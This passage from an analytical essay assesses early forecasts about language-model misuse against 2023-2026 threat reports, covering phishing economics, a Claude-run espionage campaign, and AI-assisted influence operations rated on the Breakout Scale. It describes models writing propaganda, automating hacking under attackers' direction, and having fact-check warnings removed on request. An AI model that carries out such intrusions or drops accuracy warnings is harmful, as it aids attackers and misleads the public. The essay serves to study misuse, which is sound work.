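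It is less clear how far lower costs will draw in new criminals. Heiding and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation in which phishing was generally so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up. If that is right, a large rise in profits could attract many more people. Their own estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable comes from an economic model, not from criminals' accounts.

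OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, ranging from scams to state surveillance. It concluded that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. This agrees well with claim 4 and with Hao's findings on spam. The scam operations that OpenAI banned that year mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. One scam centre, highly likely in Myanmar, also used it for work schedules and dormitory allocations. Another operation invented a group chat among supposed investors, translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one go, and sent it to victims.

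Language models also help potential victims, which the GPT-3 paper's forecasts didn't mention. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. It didn't explain how it reached this estimate, and it benefits from a favorable one. Some independent evidence suggests that models are good at the task. When Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, it was 97% accurate at detecting phishing and raised no false alarms.

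### When AI does more than write

OpenAI's conclusion soon looked incomplete. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. Claude was working as an agent, meaning it could run software and act on the results. It broke into systems, moved through them and selected which data to collect, with little human direction.

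*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how common such misuse is. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In 560 cases, the user had sought help with malicious software. Only 54 had used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most of the banned users were still using the model to prepare attacks.

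Guru and colleagues gave each account a score reflecting the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Help with phishing became less common, while help with tasks that imply the attacker is already inside a network became more common. The researchers saw more low- and mid-skilled users among those running live operations, and technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score.

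This is some of the best evidence that the caveat in claim 2 about better reliability was right, but better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected accounts they knew enough about to classify, so the 832 aren't a random sample of misuse. A high score also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a Russian espionage group, which it linked to the known group Midnight Blizzard, had automated much of its work against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI prepared the group's phishing campaigns, sent the emails and monitored the results, while the human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the process. A year earlier, OpenAI had described a group whose activity was consistent with Chinese intelligence work. Its members were still asking ChatGPT to polish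 individual phishing emails, and were only looking into how another model might automate the rest.

A state-backed group is weak evidence about ordinary criminals, but the same report describes a case closer to claim 2. A single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. Anthropic concluded that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. That may be too strong, since someone who builds custom hacking tools, as this activist did, is not a beginner, even with AI's help. The company also said it had picked its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. None of the cyber cases involved its most capable models.

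The GPT-3 paper's list of harms did not include writing malicious code or breaking into networks. Malicious code could arguably fit under the broad wording of claim 1, since code is text. Breaking into a network fits less easily, because the harm comes from what the model does with other software. Brown and colleagues came close to this idea in their section on limitations, where they suggested that useful language systems might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions" than as just making predictions. They did not consider what such a system could do for a criminal.

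## 2023 to 2026: disinformation and influence operations

Influence operations, the misuse OpenAI had feared most, are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shift public opinion. Researchers can seldom tell whether propaganda changed anyone's mind, so they usually measure how far it spread.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate operations on a six-category scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. A Category 1 operation stays in one community on one platform. A Category 2 operation reaches either several platforms or several communities, and a Category 3 operation reaches both. Mainstream media amplify a Category 4 operation, and celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify a Category 5 operation. A Category 6 operation provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

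The scale measures how far an operation spreads, so an operation could be in Category 5 if a politician repeated its false story, even if nobody believed it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits with others. For example, an attempt to frighten a few dozen exiles could succeed completely and never leave Category 1.

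Nimmo has since become principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The people behind OpenAI's ratings therefore know the scale well, but they are rating misuse of their own company's product.

### When states began using the models

Claim 3 was that state-backed groups had shown no discernible change since GPT-2, and that language models might not be worth much investment to them. One of the earliest well-dated counterexamples is a Russian propaganda site that switched to AI in September 2023. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hacking groups affiliated with China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, mostly for routine work such as research, translation and fixing code.

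OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published three months later, was the first report devoted to propaganda. The company had stopped five operations in three months, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. The Chinese network, Spamouflage, used the models to debug code, research media and write posts in four languages. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) reports that one of the Russian networks, Doppelganger, translated articles and turned them into Facebook posts.

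None of the five operations rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, and OpenAI found that its models had not meaningfully increased the operations' audiences. Nimmo warned NPR's Shannon Bond that an operation can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is looking for it.

Claim 3 seems to have held for about three years, although any early trials would probably be missing from the public record. By 2023 propagandists no longer had to invest much, because commercial models were cheap and easy to use.

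### Propaganda written by GPT-3

The analysts behind claim 3 had also argued that nobody had convincingly shown language models to be much better than existing ways of producing text. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested this with GPT-3. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that had probably served the Iranian or Russian state. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, and the researchers discarded outputs only for being too short or too long.

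The researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. Each person first rated their agreement with the main claims of four articles without reading them, which provided the control data. They then read articles on the other two topics. One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
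|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unfiltered | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's best article per topic, from the edited prompt | 52.7% |

Without human help, GPT-3 was therefore slightly less persuasive than the real propagandists, but a little editing made it about as persuasive. The analysts were right that it was not much better than existing methods, but it came close to matching them with much less work.

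Only 38.7% of respondents found the original articles trustworthy, so the comparison did not set a high standard. Respondents also gave their opinions in a survey, soon after reading. The 19-point gain from GPT-3's unfiltered articles is the effect on people who read one, and most propaganda has difficulty attracting readers.

### A Russian site before and after AI

DC Weekly, part of a Russian operation, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Until September 20, 2023, it copied articles almost word for word, largely from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that date, it used a language model to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used this switch as a natural experiment in *Generative propaganda*.

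A note left in one article identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-3. The model probably wrote the note, and language models are often wrong about their own version, so the actual model could have been a newer one from OpenAI.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as it had during an earlier, busier period. The researchers used that period as the baseline because output had slowed in the two months before the switch. Articles published after the switch also covered a wider range of topics.

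To test persuasiveness, the team randomly chose ten articles on the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Articles from both periods substantially increased readers' agreement with their main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

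This is better evidence than a laboratory test because the propagandists themselves chose how to use the model. But it can't prove that AI caused the increase in output, because, as Wack and colleagues acknowledge, the operators may have changed other things at the same time. Easier writing is an odd explanation for the increase, since copying and pasting already took almost no effort. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, which may have sped up selection. Rewriting let them give mainstream news a partisan slant and made the copying harder to spot.

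DC Weekly's most successful story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The case confirms the misinformation part of claim 1, but the AI's contribution was probably indirect. Wack and colleagues thought that the AI-rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine, so that readers would believe a few carefully crafted lies.

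### Does anyone need to read the output?

According to claim 5, a person must filter what a model writes, and this limits the size of an operation. The persuasion experiment gives some idea of how much filtering helped with GPT-3. Two of the 18 articles missed their intended point, a failure rate of 11%, far above the 1% in the GPT-3 paper's example. Removing them raised average agreement by only about two percentage points, so a propagandist with no time to read the drafts would have lost very little persuasive effect.

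Some operators clearly didn't read the generated text before publishing it. Bad Grammar, OpenAI's name for one of the Russian operations in its May 2024 report, posted a model's refusal on Telegram. Quartz reported that the message began "As an AI language model, I am here to assist", followed by an explanation of why the model could not pose as a particular 57-year-old man. DC Weekly published parts of its instructions to the model, including a note that an article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians".

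Such mistakes help investigators, and Wack and colleagues used them to date the site's switch to AI. But the mistakes seem to have done the operators little harm. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the same operation quickly set up several similar sites.

The largest test of claim 5 comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If 1% of the articles had been incoherent, that would be about 89, or little more than one per site. This would matter only to an operator who cared about the sites' reputation with careful readers. Checking every article would also have been feasible, since it would take about 300 hours at two minutes each, although the checker would need to know about 20 languages.

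All the sites shared one hosting setup, and on one day in September 2025 they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. These patterns, rather than bad prose, exposed the network. It also had more than 250 fake accounts on X set up to comment on the stories, but Anthropic found little sign of real readers and rated the operation Category 2.

One person working alone in rural Bangladesh automated even more of the process. The operator's program had Claude invent news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. Other software turned the text into videos and scheduled them for YouTube. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 false stories with very little supervision. Anthropic rated the operation Category 3.

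Claim 5 was reasonable for the models of 2020, but these cases suggest that the limit it described has largely gone. People still do a great deal in the more professional operations, but not the job Brown and colleagues had in mind. Staff working for Russian state media chose the stories and the slant themselves and used Claude as a sub-editor. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, a staff member told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

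### The two operations of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI reported on two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, that had reached much larger audiences than most. It put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had placed at that level, and the Iranian one in Category 4.

The Russian group secretly ran a think tank called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians and did their research in good faith. These employees, rather than a model, produced much of what the centre published.

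The group's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. In May 2026, by its own account, it posed as a Peruvian education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. That month the group also released a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

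The group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see its models creating campaign content, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Category 5 rating therefore does not prove that AI propaganda had become effective. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. However, a forged email to schools is short enough for a person to write in minutes. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

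AI-written text probably mattered more in the Iranian operation. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that AI had helped the operators sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. But many of the articles drew few comments or reactions.

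### More text, but how much more effect?

These ratings can support two quite different views of what AI has changed.

| Operation | Reported | Category | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from four countries | May 2024 | 2 at most | Social media and websites |
| French agency's fake news sites | September 2026 | 2 | Its own sites and X accounts |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | September 2026 | 2 | About 1,000 fake X accounts |
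| Invented news in Bangladesh | September 2026 | 3 | Videos on several platforms |
| Three Iranian state bodies | September 2026 | 3 | Iranian messaging apps and other platforms |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | September 2026 | 4 | FM radio |
| Iranian fake journalists: comments | October 2026 | 2 | Social media |
| Iranian fake journalists: articles | October 2026 | 4 | Real news outlets |
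| Russian front think tank | October 2026 | 5 | Fakes that the press picked up |

One view is that easily produced text has changed little because reaching an audience is the hard part. The table supports this, since the operations rated 4 or 5 all got into real media. The Iranian case is especially useful because the same operators used the same AI service for both articles and social media comments. Their articles in real outlets reached Category 4, while their batches of comments stayed in Category 2. OpenAI found a similar pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed. It also said both October operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier.

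The other view is that operations are growing in scale and reach. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had made production faster and larger in scale, although researchers had also expected better and more sophisticated campaigns. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, described a speed and scale "that we've never seen before". Leaked documents suggested that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The highest rating in OpenAI's reports rose from 2 in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026.

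The growth in production is well supported. The growth in reach is much less certain, because it rests on a few cases that companies chose to publish, and AI's part in the most successful one seems to have been small. Many recent operations still failed. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave a low rating, Category 1, to a China-linked campaign about tariffs and American data centres. But low ratings may understate the danger, because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have done.

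The ratings also show little about intimidation, which can do serious harm without going viral. CyberScoop reported that the Chinese group that targeted Japan's prime minister had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its methods included forging documents and flooding social media companies with false complaints about dissidents' accounts. An operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement copied a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran.

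DiResta considers it unsettled whether any of this changes public opinion. The two persuasion studies show that people who read an AI-written article tend to move towards its claims, at least briefly. Threat reports show that most of this material reaches few people. Neither type of evidence measures how months of exposure affect a population. From what is known so far, most of these campaigns seem unlikely to have a large effect on public opinion, but a large effect is harder to rule out for the few that get into the news.

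### Firms for hire and office work

Section 6.1 sorted threat actors by skill and resources but did not discuss firms that sell influence campaigns. Such firms make the sorting less useful, because a customer with no skill can buy a professional campaign. Goldstein and colleagues did expect this in January 2023. An Israeli company, STOIC, ran one of the five operations in the May 2024 report. The French agency took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. The platform aimed at Malaysia came from an Istanbul technology company, which used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 constituencies.

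The GPT-3 paper also didn't foresee how much propagandists would use AI for office work. In 2025 OpenAI found Chinese operators using ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their own trolling. The Iranian state bodies had Claude draft doctrine manuals and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to recommend which radio staff to fire. This paperwork probably makes the operations more efficient rather than more persuasive, but it has given investigators an unusually good view of how these groups work.

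Chatbots may also spread propaganda. They occasionally link to websites and posts that belong to foreign influence operations, according to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026). The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, so a site with almost no human readers might still reach people through a chatbot that searches the web.
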